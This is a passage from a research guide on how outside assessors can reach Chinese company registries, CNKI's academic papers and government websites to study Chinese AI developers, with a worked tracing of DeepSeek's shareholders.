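SAMR publishes company records on the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System (GSXT), a free site available only in Chinese. An entry covers shareholders and their capital contributions, key personnel, branches, permits, penalties, annual reports and a log of changes, according to Legalmondo's *How to Find Company Information in China* (2025). It also lists the legal representative, who can sign binding agreements for the company. Every entity has an eighteen-character code, which Infoproff's *Business register in China* describes as the key for looking it up. Searching by code is safer than searching by name because names can be nearly identical. For example, the Chinese names of two DeepSeek shareholders, Hangzhou Chengyan and Hangzhou Chengli, differ by a single character.

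Newcomers misread registered capital more often than any other figure. It is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, and SAMR's 2024 company registration rules (*公司登记管理实施办法*) give the shareholders of a limited company up to five years from its founding to do so. It is also almost useless for judging what a company is worth. DeepSeek's registered capital is 19.9 million yuan (about $3 million), while Yicai Global puts its valuation at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The same rules list nine items that a business licence must carry, and shareholders are not among them, so a scanned licence from a company's sales team does not show who owns the company.

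Chinese company records are good by international standards. Companies in China must disclose their shareholders, which Delaware, New York and California do not require, as the consultancy Secretariat explains in Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025* (2025). The records also list subsidiaries, investments, and former shareholders going back about five to ten years. Companies report their assets, revenue and profit to SAMR, but the rules let them keep these figures private, and most do. Many publish a headcount, which gives a rough idea of size, though some employers underreport staff to avoid paying pension contributions.

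The local SAMR office holds a fuller file containing some of the most useful documents, including, according to Legalmondo, the articles of association and the resolutions of shareholders and directors. Only the company and a few others, such as notaries and lawyers acting for a party to a matter, can ask to see this file. This makes it harder for outside researchers to establish who controls a company, because the articles can give some shareholders a larger share of the votes than of the equity.

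The registered shareholder may also be holding the shares for someone else. In one case Secretariat describes, a person recorded as a substantial investor in a listed company was also on a city's list of employees receiving rent subsidies. An employee receiving a rent subsidy was unlikely to have had the money for such an investment, and was probably holding the shares for another investor.

### What company databases add

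On GSXT, a user looks up one company at a time. Other databases add links between firms, which speeds up work that would otherwise take days.

Company lookup software can produce a chart of ultimate control. It traces each corporate shareholder to its own shareholders, multiplies the percentages along every path and adds up the results. If a ministry owns half of a fund, and the fund owns 40 percent of an AI developer, the chart shows the ministry holding 20 percent of the developer. This is a fair measure of who has a claim on the profits but a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because the manager of a partnership can cast all of the partnership's votes in a company while owning almost none of the partnership.

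The other is a reverse search, from a person to all their companies. On 4 December 2026 DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) republished a Tianyancha search that linked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to sixteen active firms, mostly as a shareholder. In the same item, the log of changes shows DeepSeek's registered capital rising from 10 million yuan to 15 million in April, 16.4 million in July and 19.9 million in November. The last two increases match its two rounds of outside funding.

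Reverse searches produce false matches because so many Chinese people share names. GIJN's *Open Source Guide to Investigating Chinese Companies*, written for journalists, treats a match as a lead that needs further checking. According to Secretariat, the databases use personal identifiers that the public can't see to tell namesakes apart, and they sometimes make mistakes. Even so, they allow more than Hong Kong's registry, which lets users search for a person's directorships but not their shareholdings.

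### How foreign users lost access in 2022 and 2023

Wind was the first to restrict foreign access. In September 2022 it began cutting off users outside the mainland from some of its data, starting with series such as home sales, and late that year it told some customers why. Zhu and Xie, in *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*, trace the decision to the CAC. One source heard from a Wind salesperson that the CAC had asked the company to stop supplying certain data offshore, and another heard from a different salesperson that the cause was the CAC's new data-export rules, which took effect in September 2022. Both accounts are anonymous and second-hand, but the timing fits. Neither Wind nor the CAC commented, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the situation.

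By spring 2023, clients outside the mainland could no longer open Wind's registry module, the part of the service most relevant here, which covered more than 200 million enterprises, according to Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). They lost access to shareholding structures and the names of ultimate controllers. Accounts differ on how much other access they lost. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg that the rest of the service worked and that they had renewed without trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported that some think tanks and research firms could not renew, for what Wind called "compliance" reasons. Both accounts could be true if Wind treated banks and think tanks differently.

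Company-lookup websites then restricted foreign access too. Qichacha, which Wind partly owns, began requiring a mainland phone number in April 2023. By July, The China Project had found that Tianyancha opened only for visitors with internet addresses in mainland China. Aiqicha, which belongs to the search company Baidu, displayed a notice that it did not support access from outside the mainland.

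All of these records stayed available inside China, so they were blocked and not withheld. But the barriers worked differently, and the difference affects what an assessor can lawfully do about them:

- **Withdrawn licences.** Wind knows who its clients are and stopped selling them a product. Changing the internet connection does not help. A multinational's Shanghai office may still have the module, but sending the results to headquarters brings in the data-export rules.
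- **Real-name registration.** Each mainland phone number leads back to an identified person, so anyone who lends one to a foreign researcher may have to answer for the searches.
- **Blocking by location.** A Chinese citizen in Paris cannot open the page, and an American in Shanghai can.

A site can restrict foreign access in more than one way. According to Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a list the investigative group keeps for researchers, Qichacha's domestic site now requires both a Chinese internet address and a Chinese mobile number.

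### What foreign users can get in 2026

Qichacha has reopened the most. In November 2023 it became the first business database to pass the CAC's security assessment for data exports, according to Shen's *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval*. It planned to start with corporate customers in Singapore and Hong Kong, and promised the same types of data it offers in mainland China. Reuters, citing the state news agency Xinhua, also described the approval as the first for enterprise credit information.

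The overseas edition, QCC, now has a free tier as well. Searching for a company by name brings up its status, address, shareholders, directors and some indicators of beneficial ownership in English, with credits that renew daily, according to QCC. Paid reports on individuals add former posts, business partners and court proceedings. The service covers partnerships, which Chinese start-ups often use to bring in investors. QCC says it does not cover public institutions, a category that includes most Chinese universities and many state research institutes, so an assessor can look up a company that Tsinghua University has invested in but not the university itself.

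Wind still sells its terminal, for nearly 40,000 yuan ($5,500) a year according to GIJN, but it is unclear whether foreign clients have regained access to the registry module. There is also no clear sign that Tianyancha or Aiqicha has opened an equivalent of QCC. Bellingcat lists two smaller options that load abroad without a login, one of them run by Alibaba. Both give basic details, such as a company's registration code, but users need a Chinese phone number or a Chinese account to see shareholders.

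It is hard to establish whether GSXT loads from abroad. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, says basic company information in China is relatively straightforward to obtain, which is probably true for people living there. Bellingcat reports that the official site blocks foreign VPNs and requires users to register with their legal name, Chinese identity card number and Chinese phone number. QCC's *GSXT (NECIPS)* (2026) describes the site as frequently inaccessible from foreign networks, but QCC has a reason to stress this because it sells an alternative.

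The most careful test appears in *Chinese official registries* (2026), by a seller of supplier checks who works in China. On 9 and 15 August, the author sent automated requests to GSXT from an ordinary home connection on the mainland and got an error code every time, so the site was rejecting scripts even from within China. When the author ran the test from abroad, seven of eight official sites failed. A government site included as a control also failed, while a commercial one loaded. The fault was somewhere in the connection, so the test from abroad doesn't show whether the registries block foreign users.

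An outside assessor should plan to work without GSXT. A failed search there is no evidence that a company doesn't exist.

### Lawful substitutes

Several other sources provide some of the same information. The last column of the table covers the risk to people as well as to the assessor.

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCC | Companies and partnerships; no public institutions | Short, by its own account | Free credits, then paid reports | Low; the CAC approved the export |
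| Foreign data firms | Varies; some add state and military links | Minutes for one record, longer for analysis | Per record or by subscription | Low for the buyer; depends on how the firm collects |
| Chinese business press | Well-known companies only | Two days in DeepSeek's case | Usually free | Low |
| Stock-exchange filings | Listed companies | Set by reporting dates | Free | Very low |
| Hong Kong registry | Hong Kong companies; people searchable as directors only | Short | Small fees | Low |
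| Archived copies | Whatever someone saved; few pages behind logins | Fixed at the date of capture | Free | Low |
| Counsel in China | Sometimes the full registration file | Depends on the local office | Highest | Falls on people in China |

QCC is the obvious place to start, but an assessor doing sensitive work should assume that a Chinese company can see every search. QCC is a wholly owned subsidiary of Qichacha and advertises a partnership with SAMR. The CAC's approval covers the export of the data but does not protect what the user later does with it.

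Foreign vendors avoid this problem. Datenna, a Dutch firm, opened an American subsidiary in 2023 and works mainly for the US government. Its American head, Martijn Rasser, told Axios in *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* that it shows clients what role a company has in China's economy and how firms and the people inside them interact, which is far more than a registry entry provides. Know Your Customer's *China Company Registry* is a cheaper option that offers single records drawn from GSXT, usually within minutes, and advertises that its search worked without interruption in the thirty days to 11 November 2026. If that is accurate, commercial intermediaries have a dependable route to data that most foreign visitors cannot load. Buyers rarely learn what the route is, but they should ask, because a vendor that relies on staff or contractors in China has moved the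 legal risk onto those people.

None of this is necessary for listed companies. Bellingcat notes that the disclosure site for the Shenzhen and Shanghai exchanges opens from any country without registration. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, has published free monthly files since April 2025 that match those identifiers to Qichacha's codes (GLEIF, 2025). An assessor can use them to connect a Chinese entry to the same company's records elsewhere without relying on a translated name.

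Archived copies work best when assessors make their own. GIJN warns that the Internet Archive covers Chinese sites unevenly, especially pages behind logins, and recommends taking full-page screenshots that include the date and web address. Lawyers in China can sometimes get a company's articles of association, which no one else can, but only when acting for a party to a legal matter, not when a client simply wants to research a developer.

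### Worked example: DeepSeek's shareholders, two levels up

The example uses only news reports that anyone abroad can open. DeepSeek's legal name, which is the one to search for, translates roughly as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research.

A change registered on 17 November 2026 left DeepSeek with the level-one owners below, according to *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), a report by the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻 that cites Qichacha.

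| Direct shareholder | Share | What is visible one level up |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en (partnership) | 49.7020% | Trail stops |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.6041% | A person, so the path ends |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (partnership) | 17.2650% | 32 partners, from the second funding round |
| Hangzhou Chengli (partnership) | 7.0364% | Tencent, CATL, NetEase, JD and others, from the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% | Trail stops at a state fund |

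The report calls these the top five shareholders. The shares add up to exactly 100 percent, so there is no sixth.

Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership at level two, took in 31 new partners, and its registered contributions rose from 6,000 yuan to 3.44 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). The internet company Tencent holds 9.5653 percent, and the battery maker CATL holds the same share through three funds, as 刘 (2026) calculated in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* for the business daily Yicai. The Sichuan report missed CATL's combined share because it ranked each legal entity separately, so it placed China Mobile and CITIC Securities directly behind Tencent. An assessor who copies a list of partners without grouping related firms will make the same mistake.

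**Level two, Hangzhou Chengli.** A July report from 东方财富网, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), names the partners in this older vehicle. Tencent held just over 33 percent through two companies, and CATL was next with about 11.7 percent, plus 5 percent through a related fund.

Tencent owns 9.5653 percent of Chengyan, which owns 17.2650 percent of DeepSeek, giving Tencent an indirect stake of 1.65 percent. It also owns about 33 percent of Chengli, which owns 7.0364 percent of DeepSeek, adding about 2.3 percent if nothing has changed at Chengli since July. Tencent's total stake in DeepSeek would then be about 4 percent.

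The state's share depends on which investors count as state-backed. The national AI fund directly holds 0.39 percent. Including the stakes China Mobile and China Telecom hold through Chengyan raises the share to 2.2 percent. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) also counts CITIC Securities as state-backed, which raises it to 3.5 percent. Liu's Yicai article (刘) repeats a press report that state capital supplied 27 percent of the second round. That would put the total at about 4.9 percent, but confirming it from the registry would require tracing every fund among the 32 partners.

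Control of the partnerships doesn't follow the money invested in them. Both Hangzhou partnerships have the same executive partner, Hangzhou Chengce, a small consultancy that is 99 percent owned by Liang. Before the new investors arrived, Chengce held 5,000 of Chengyan's 6,000 yuan, or 83.33 percent. Its share has since fallen to 0.0001 percent, about what 5,000 yuan would now represent. An executive partner normally acts for the whole partnership, so Liang can direct a 17 percent block of DeepSeek's votes despite Chengce's tiny contribution. Yicai's English version of the story names the investors but omits this arrangement, which is a good reason to read the Chinese version.

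With his own shares and those of the two partnerships, Liang can direct 49.9 percent of the company. Whether he has a majority on paper depends on who runs Ningbo Cheng'en, the largest shareholder. The reports that list the partners of the two Hangzhou vehicles focused on the new money and don't list Ningbo Cheng'en's partners. Liang very probably controls it too, and Liu writes that he remains in charge of DeepSeek, but the percentages alone don't prove it. QCC covers partnerships, so the natural next step is to look up Ningbo Cheng'en there, which may take only a free credit.

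The report that outside investors have no votes comes from the press. The partnership agreements and DeepSeek's articles of association would confirm or refute this, but neither is public. The registry also doesn't show what anyone paid. Tencent's registered contribution to Chengyan works out at about 330 million yuan, but Zheng (郑) cites a report that Tencent invested 10 billion. The percentages support that report, since 9.5653 percent of the reported 105.5 billion yuan round is 10.1 billion.

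Sources can also differ on dates. The Sichuan report dates Chengyan's capital increase to the end of October. 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026), which cites GSXT directly, dates the registered change to 17 November. The later date is better to quote because it comes from the official record. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* had reported the main facts of the round, including the presence of powerful state-backed institutions, before the registry showed any of the new partners.

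DeepSeek's ownership is also unusually easy to trace, because its investors used Hangzhou partnerships that have to file in China. If a developer has a Cayman Islands parent, researchers may not be able to trace its ownership past the first level, because many offshore jurisdictions have no public database of company ownership, as Han Kun notes.

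## Finding Chinese research: CNKI's suspension and return

Papers and theses are more useful for learning what a developer's engineers know and where they trained than ownership records, which contain little about either. Most people looking for Chinese-language papers and theses start with China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database that Tsinghua University founded. Foreign subscribers lost access to part of CNKI in April 2023 and had regained most of that access a year later.

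### What CNKI holds

CNKI has more than 200 million papers, including 95 percent of copyrighted academic papers in Chinese, according to Caixin's *China Fines Top Academic Database $6.84 Million* (2023). Its main collection, of journals, covered 8,490 Chinese journals and 62 million full-text articles in autumn 2024, according to RUDN University Library in Moscow. The thesis collection had more than 570,000 doctoral theses, the oldest from 1984. CNKI also sells conference papers, newspapers, yearbooks, patents and census tables.

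CNKI is easier to replace than the 95 percent figure suggests, because rival databases carry many of the same journals. CNKI said in 2022 that about 40 percent of its subscription material was exclusive, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*.

Foreign scholars came to depend on CNKI partly because they could not travel. Straton Papagianneas, then a doctoral student at Leiden University studying China's governance of advanced technologies, told the South China Morning Post that he used CNKI because fieldwork was impossible. Older scholars remember working from paper copies of university journals. In Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023), William Hurst of Cambridge compares CNKI's arrival to suddenly having a "Chinese JSTOR", a reference to the American digital library.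 Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku adds that CNKI may be the only place to find good scholars at obscure provincial institutions.

East View's *China Research Spotlight* counts nearly 167,000 journal articles, 27,000 theses and 37,000 Chinese patents on AI in CNKI. East View distributes CNKI in North America and Britain, so it would benefit from defining AI broadly.

### The review, the suspension and the fine

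CNKI faced disputes within China before foreign users lost any access. In April 2022, according to China Daily, the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said it would replace CNKI with other databases after reports that CNKI was insisting on a fee of more than 10 million yuan ($1.6 million). Authors were angry too. Caixin's *How China's Biggest Academic Library Got Shrouded in Copyright Disputes* (2022) opens with Zhao Dexin, an 89-year-old economic historian who had spent three years in a legal battle. In May 2022, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into CNKI.

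The CAC began its cybersecurity review of CNKI on 24 June 2022. Industry data on defence, telecommunications, transport, health, finance and other fields prompted the review, according to Global Times' *China launches cybersecurity review into online academic database* (2022). The CAC also mentioned sensitive information on major projects and core technologies.

On 17 March 2023 CNKI's operator told foreign institutions that part of their access would stop on 1 April. In its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services*, the company cited the data-export rules of September 2022 and promised to carry out the required assessments. Times Higher Education attributed the cut to a directive from the security services, but CNKI's explanation is more likely because the Cyberspace Administration of China administers those rules.

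Subscribers lost more CNKI collections than the four that most reports listed: theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. CrossAsia, the Asian studies service of the Berlin State Library, listed the same four and told readers that journals, monographs, reference works and general yearbooks were unaffected. The Council on East Asian Libraries' *Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), which three other librarians' groups co-signed, adds patents, and East View's lists show that subscribers also lost collections on law, technical standards and medicine.

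The loss of the statistical yearbooks was smaller than it looked, because CNKI gave the University of California temporary use of its general yearbooks, which included all the suspended ones. California Digital Library's *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* explained how to find them there. Librarians were more upset that CNKI had cut off material that some libraries owned in perpetuity.

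The CAC fined CNKI 50 million yuan ($6.84 million) in September 2023. The Shanghai government's *China's top academic literature database fined US$6.84m for mishandling personal information* (2023) attributes the fine to 14 CNKI apps that had collected personal information without consent, offered no way to cancel an account, and failed to delete users' data promptly after they left. None of these violations concerned foreign access to CNKI.

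### How access came back

The table combines the University of Hong Kong Libraries' *Important Notice*, the April 2024 update of East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map*, and the University of California's account of CNKI's return.

| CNKI collection | University of Hong Kong | North American subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Journals, general yearbooks, reference works | Open throughout | Open throughout |
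| Theses | Back in July 2023 | Back by April 2024 |
| Conference papers | Back in July 2023 | Back in March 2024 |
| Statistical yearbooks, census, law | Back in April 2024 | Back in March 2024 |
| Patents, hospital data | Suspended | Still suspended in April 2024 |
| Citation index | Discontinued | Still suspended in April 2024 |
| State science and technology achievements | Discontinued | Not listed |

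CNKI had told libraries to expect a gap of three to six months. American libraries waited a year, but the estimate was right for theses in Hong Kong. Lingnan University Library (2023) also announced their return on 10 July. Hong Kong Baptist University may never have lost them, since HKBU Library told readers in *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023) that theses would not be affected.

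CNKI restored North American access to theses in stages, and most of those on AI came later. It divides theses by subject into ten series, lettered A to J. In March 2024 it reopened three series for testing, covering the humanities, education and social sciences, and economics, according to Cheng Yu Tung East Asian Library's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024). The other seven stayed closed for some weeks longer, including series I, electronics and information science, where most AI theses belong, and series G, which covers politics, military affairs and law.

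All ten series were back by late April, according to the California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). But the University of California subscribes only to series F, G, H and J, so its readers still can't open a computer science thesis from series I.

Hurst had guessed that officials worried about documents going abroad before reviewers or the state had vetted them. No official has confirmed this, but the pattern fits his guess fairly well. Journals, which have editors and referees, stayed open, while theses and conference papers did not, and literature returned before electronics.

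### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, some scholars feared that the suspension would be permanent, and others that it would spread to the whole database, but neither happened. Kerry Brown of King's College London said at the time that if the reasons were technical, China should restore full access soon, and if they were not, it would have a far weaker case for complaining about its bad press in the West. A year is slow for a technical problem, but the main collections did come back, around the time the CAC eased its data-export rules. This looks more like a company working through a new legal procedure than a decision to shut foreigners out.

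Other warnings concerned what researchers would do during the suspension, and CNKI's later return doesn't refute them. Vilma Seeberg of Kent State University expected scholars to go back to asking contacts in China to take risks to send them data. Victor Shih said he would try a virtual private network. Jonas Lindner, a doctoral student at Würzburg, pointed out that colleagues had recently lost other Chinese research platforms, and CNKI's return did not restore access to those.

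Tessa Baker of CSET and Ed Vickers of Kyushu University both feared that foreigners with less information would misjudge China. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) compares the effect of closing off journals to the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that Americans wrongly believed existed during the Cold War. Nobody has shown that the CNKI suspension caused such a mistake, and one year without some collections was probably too short to cause a large one.

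### What has not come back

It is unclear whether foreign subscribers have regained access to the patents since April 2024. This hardly matters for AI, because patent offices publish patents and free foreign databases carry Chinese ones. The closed database of state science and technology achievements is a more serious loss for anyone tracing a developer's government projects. The database also covers the sort of material the CAC said it was worried about.

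The journal collection also has gaps that the 2023 suspension did not cause. CNKI removed some articles to check whether it had the authors' permission, and California Digital Library warned in 2024 that readers could neither find these in searches nor download them. East View was trying to identify which journals had lost articles. In their joint statement, the librarians had already asked CNKI to stop deleting index entries, so that researchers could at least learn that a removed item existed. Shih said that CNKI was already withholding thousands of articles from foreign users before 2023.

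MLex (2026) reported that in July 2026 CNKI also began removing papers that list AI systems, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, as authors. The removals affect readers in China too.

Analysts who count papers have regained less access than researchers who read them. CSET used to include CNKI in the merged collection of records behind its statistics, and its *Counting AI Research* explained that leaving CNKI out could change the results. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, now covers only English-language work in its research almanac because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data difficult to get. The Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* tells users to treat figures on Chinese articles with caution. A chart of "Chinese AI research" drawn from this data therefore mostly shows what Chinese scientists publish in English.

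### Which AI research appears only in Chinese

CNKI matters little for judging what a developer's models can do, because developers publish much of their technical work in English on open servers, as do many of the academics around them. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched in both languages for Chinese research on whether language models can lead to general AI. They reviewed 63 papers and highlighted 24. Twelve of the 24 are on the preprint server arXiv, and only one is in a Chinese-language journal. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, are both co-authors on one of the arXiv papers, from 2021.

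This sample probably overstates the share of work in English. Of the 78 papers Hannas and colleagues first retrieved, 35 came from CSET's merged collection, which has relatively few Chinese-language publications. They were also looking for research on the limits of large models, and scientists everywhere tend to publish such research in English.

Theses are the largest body of work that an English-language search misses. For the 2023 CSET study, Hannas and his co-authors collected 850 papers on research that might lead to general AI. Judging by titles, they thought theses might contain a higher proportion of relevant work than journals. They couldn't read any theses because Georgetown University, which hosts CSET, did not subscribe to the collection; the suspension was not the cause. A thesis normally names the author's supervisor and laboratory, so it can also show where an engineer at an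 AI developer trained.

Chinese-language journals are useful for studying ties to the state and the military. The CSET team set aside thousands of routine papers on subjects such as drones and self-driving cars. It also passed over an unusually large number on face and gait recognition, behaviour prediction and military uses, mostly because the technology was old. These papers are a good starting point for an assessor who wants to know which laboratories work for the police or the army, though the team cautioned that countries don't usually publish their strategic research.

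Chinese academics also debate policy and safety, and Papagianneas said their arguments often feed into policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes an early example on safety, a 2021 paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Huang Tiejun, a founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote it in Chinese with six colleagues. Someone who searched only in English could easily conclude that leading Chinese scientists ignored the subject until ChatGPT appeared.

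### A search routine

Suppose an assessor wants to know what a developer's chief scientist worked on before joining the company.

1. **Search in English first.** Try arXiv, conference proceedings, the scientist's own page and the websites of former institutes, which often feature selected papers.

2. **Find the name in Chinese characters.** English-language journals spell Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, sometimes with initials only, so that 朱松纯 (Zhu Songchun) can become "Zhu, S." The CSET team, one of whom had written a book on the problem, could not match 30 percent of first authors in English-language publications to their characters. Chinese-language papers often cite their authors' English work, which can supply the link.

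3. **Search CNKI's overseas site.** Searching is free, though reading costs money, according to a guide that Japan's National Diet Library updated on 29 September 2026. Then search again with the co-authors, laboratories and grant numbers in the first results. CSET found that a second round like this can double the number of papers.

4. **Try the rivals.** Wanfang has more than 8,800 Chinese journals, with free searching and registration for full text. Cqvip, also known as VIP, is another. The Chinese Academy of Sciences named both as replacements for CNKI in 2022.

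5. **Ask a library.** The National Diet Library is the only institution in Japan that subscribes to CNKI's journals in every field, and it takes orders for copies by post. It doesn't have the theses, so for those try a university with the right series. The National Library of China also supplies copies, but a Chinese state institution then has a record of the request.

6. **Look for free copies and abstracts.** China's open-access policy relies mainly on authors depositing papers in repositories, as McKenna (2026), in *Open Access in China*, explains for the publisher MDPI. There is also ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server, and a separate site with machine translations of its papers. JSTChina, a free Japanese service, has about 2.29 million records from some 770 Chinese science and medical journals, but users must search in Japanese.

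7. **Save each paper, with the date and the route.** Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, recommends publishing an "access-and-constraint statement" that tells readers what the researcher couldn't reach. Don't download in bulk. In 2023 HKU Libraries advised readers to retrieve what they needed before the cut-off, and reminded them in the next sentence that excessive downloading was prohibited.

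### Telling a missing paper from a blocked one

If CNKI shows a paper's abstract but the full text can't be downloaded, the paper exists but access is blocked, usually because the library doesn't subscribe to that collection. A librarian can quickly confirm this. During the suspension, abstracts stayed visible in some collections while other collections disappeared completely, so a search with no results could also mean that access was blocked.

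If a CNKI search finds nothing, researchers can search for the exact Chinese title in Wanfang and the National Library of China's catalogue. A match in either shows that the paper exists and the problem is with CNKI. If neither has it, they can check the page numbers in the journal issue on CNKI. An issue that jumps from page 40 to page 49 is probably missing an article.

An article may be missing because of a copyright check, an AI system listed as an author, a retraction or censorship, and the gap doesn't show which. Retractions are hard to rule out because databases handle them badly. Xu (2024), in *Irregularities in the Handling of Retracted Papers in Chinese Academic Journal Databases*, examined 404 retracted papers and found improper handling in CNKI, Wanfang and VIP. Censorship becomes more plausible if the missing articles share a sensitive subject and other articles from the same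 issues are still available.

OpenAlex, a free index of the world's research, is a poor place to check. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that CNKI supplied 60 to 70 percent of OpenAlex's Chinese records for 2003 to 2011 but almost none for 2016, years before the CAC's review. As a result, Chinese research output appears to fall sharply in OpenAlex after 2011, while two commercial indexes show steady growth. Filtering by language doesn't help, because OpenAlex labelled many of the CNKI papers as English. Zheng and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were in Chinese.

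## Reading government websites from abroad

Chinese government websites are worth the effort of checking because government offices publish much of what outsiders can learn about an AI developer's dealings with the state. But when a page is unavailable, it may have been deleted or blocked, or the connection may just be bad. These websites have no equivalent of the librarian who can often find out why a journal article is missing.

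### What the sites hold on AI developers

Procurement notices give the most direct evidence of state ties. A tender sets out what an office wants to buy, and the award notice normally names the supplier and the price. Tenders can be surprisingly explicit. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) draws on tenders for systems that catch people bypassing China's internet controls. The buyers mostly wanted to link each user to a real name, profile them, see through encryption and keep evidence. People outside China were therefore still obtaining such documents in late November 2026, although readers inside China may have passed them on.

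Subsidies and computing projects are mostly local matters. City governments announce grants and vouchers for computing power, and provincial planning offices approve the energy use of large data centres. If an approval states a site's yearly electricity consumption, an assessor can estimate the maximum number of chips that could run there, but can't tell who rents them.

The most useful official records on AI are probably the CAC's registration lists. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the developer of a generative AI product must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the service with the CAC's provincial office. The list of services gives each model's name, filing company, territory and registration number (DataGuidance, *China*, 2024). The filing company can be obscure. MLex noted that one registrant in mid-2025 was a wholly owned subsidiary of Douyin,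 ByteDance's Chinese video app, and a search for "ByteDance" could easily miss it.

Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to register. A model sold only to factories may never appear on the list, so a model's absence from it shows little.

The CAC also publishes running totals, which an assessor can use to check for missing notices. It counted 346 services at the end of March 2025, added 93 over the next three months and reported 439 at the end of June, so no notices are missing for that period. By the end of 2025 the list had 748 services, plus 435 applications that run on registered models, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 more services for January and February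 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April. That makes 868 services, provided the CAC removed none.

### Brussee's test of 13,508 websites

In November 2025 Vincent Brussee, a Leiden University researcher who had also worked on the earlier MERICS test, tried to open every government website in China. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026, Journal of Cybersecurity) used 13,508 addresses from the official national database of these sites. More than 8,000 belonged to prefectures (the tier between province and county) and their departments, and only 63 to national bodies.

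He sent ordinary web requests through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that relay someone else's traffic, so that the requests would not look like spam from a data centre. He tried each site three times, for 15 seconds each, using a different home connection each time. The 14 testing locations included Hong Kong, Taiwan and Shanghai. Shanghai was the baseline, because a site that also failed there was probably broken or had detected the test.

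In Shanghai, 91.3 percent of the sites loaded, compared with 66.4 percent in Hong Kong and 64.9 percent in Taiwan. Everywhere else, fewer than half loaded, from 49.7 percent in South Africa down to 46.7 percent in the Netherlands, about 45 percentage points below Shanghai. The headline finding that more than half of the sites are unreachable from abroad therefore includes some that did not load in Shanghai either.

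Most failures were time-outs, which affected 38 to 40 percent of requests from outside the mainland. Between 5.5 and 7 percent of sites returned a "403 Forbidden" code, meaning the server received the request and refused it. Another 2.8 percent failed in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. Administrators can cause such failures by allowing only Chinese directory servers to find a site. Brussee checked dozens of these failures by hand, and all were deliberate.

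His estimate that about 10 percent of sites geo-block foreigners is partly an extrapolation. From the United States he directly observed 1,125 blocked sites, or 8.3 percent. Requests to some other sites timed out before reaching the server, so some of those sites may block foreigners too. His arithmetic implies that 5.6 percent of them do, which brings the total to 1,420 sites, or 10.5 percent. But 5.6 percent is the share of all sites, including those that timed out, that refused American requests. Among sites whose servers the requests reached, nearly 10 percent refused, and that rate would bring the total to about 12 percent. Neither total is very reliable, because the sites that time out are mostly local ones in remote places and may block foreigners at a different rate.

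The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether access is getting worse. Brussee shares site-by-site results only on request, so an assessor can't look up the result for Hangzhou's science bureau without asking him. He also tested only one address per site, and a site's tender notices may not load even if its home page does.

### Results by province and agency

Anhui was the first province to block foreigners consistently, and has done so since October 2022 on at least 51 sub-domains of the provincial government. Henan (41 domains) and Hainan (16) also stand out. DNS blocking, by contrast, is most common in Tibet, and also occurs in Inner Mongolia, Beijing, Liaoning, Tianjin and Xinjiang. At least 41 prefecture-level cities use it on at least one website.

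National sites load more reliably than local ones, but there are exceptions. The Supreme People's Court has blocked all addresses outside the mainland from the Chinese version of its site since September 2023. MERICS found that Chinese courts had also cut the number of judgments they published by 63 percent between 2020 and 2022. Both changes make it harder for an assessor abroad to find lawsuits against a developer.

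The pattern is fairly favourable for research on the six main developers, which are based in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Beijing and Shanghai have some of the lowest time-out rates in the country, though some Beijing departments use DNS blocking. Data centres in the interior are harder to research. Inner Mongolia, which has many of the largest, is among the regions that use DNS blocking. So is Anhui's capital, Hefei, where the speech-recognition company iFlytek is based, and some servers in Anhui also reject foreign visitors.

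### Why local offices differ

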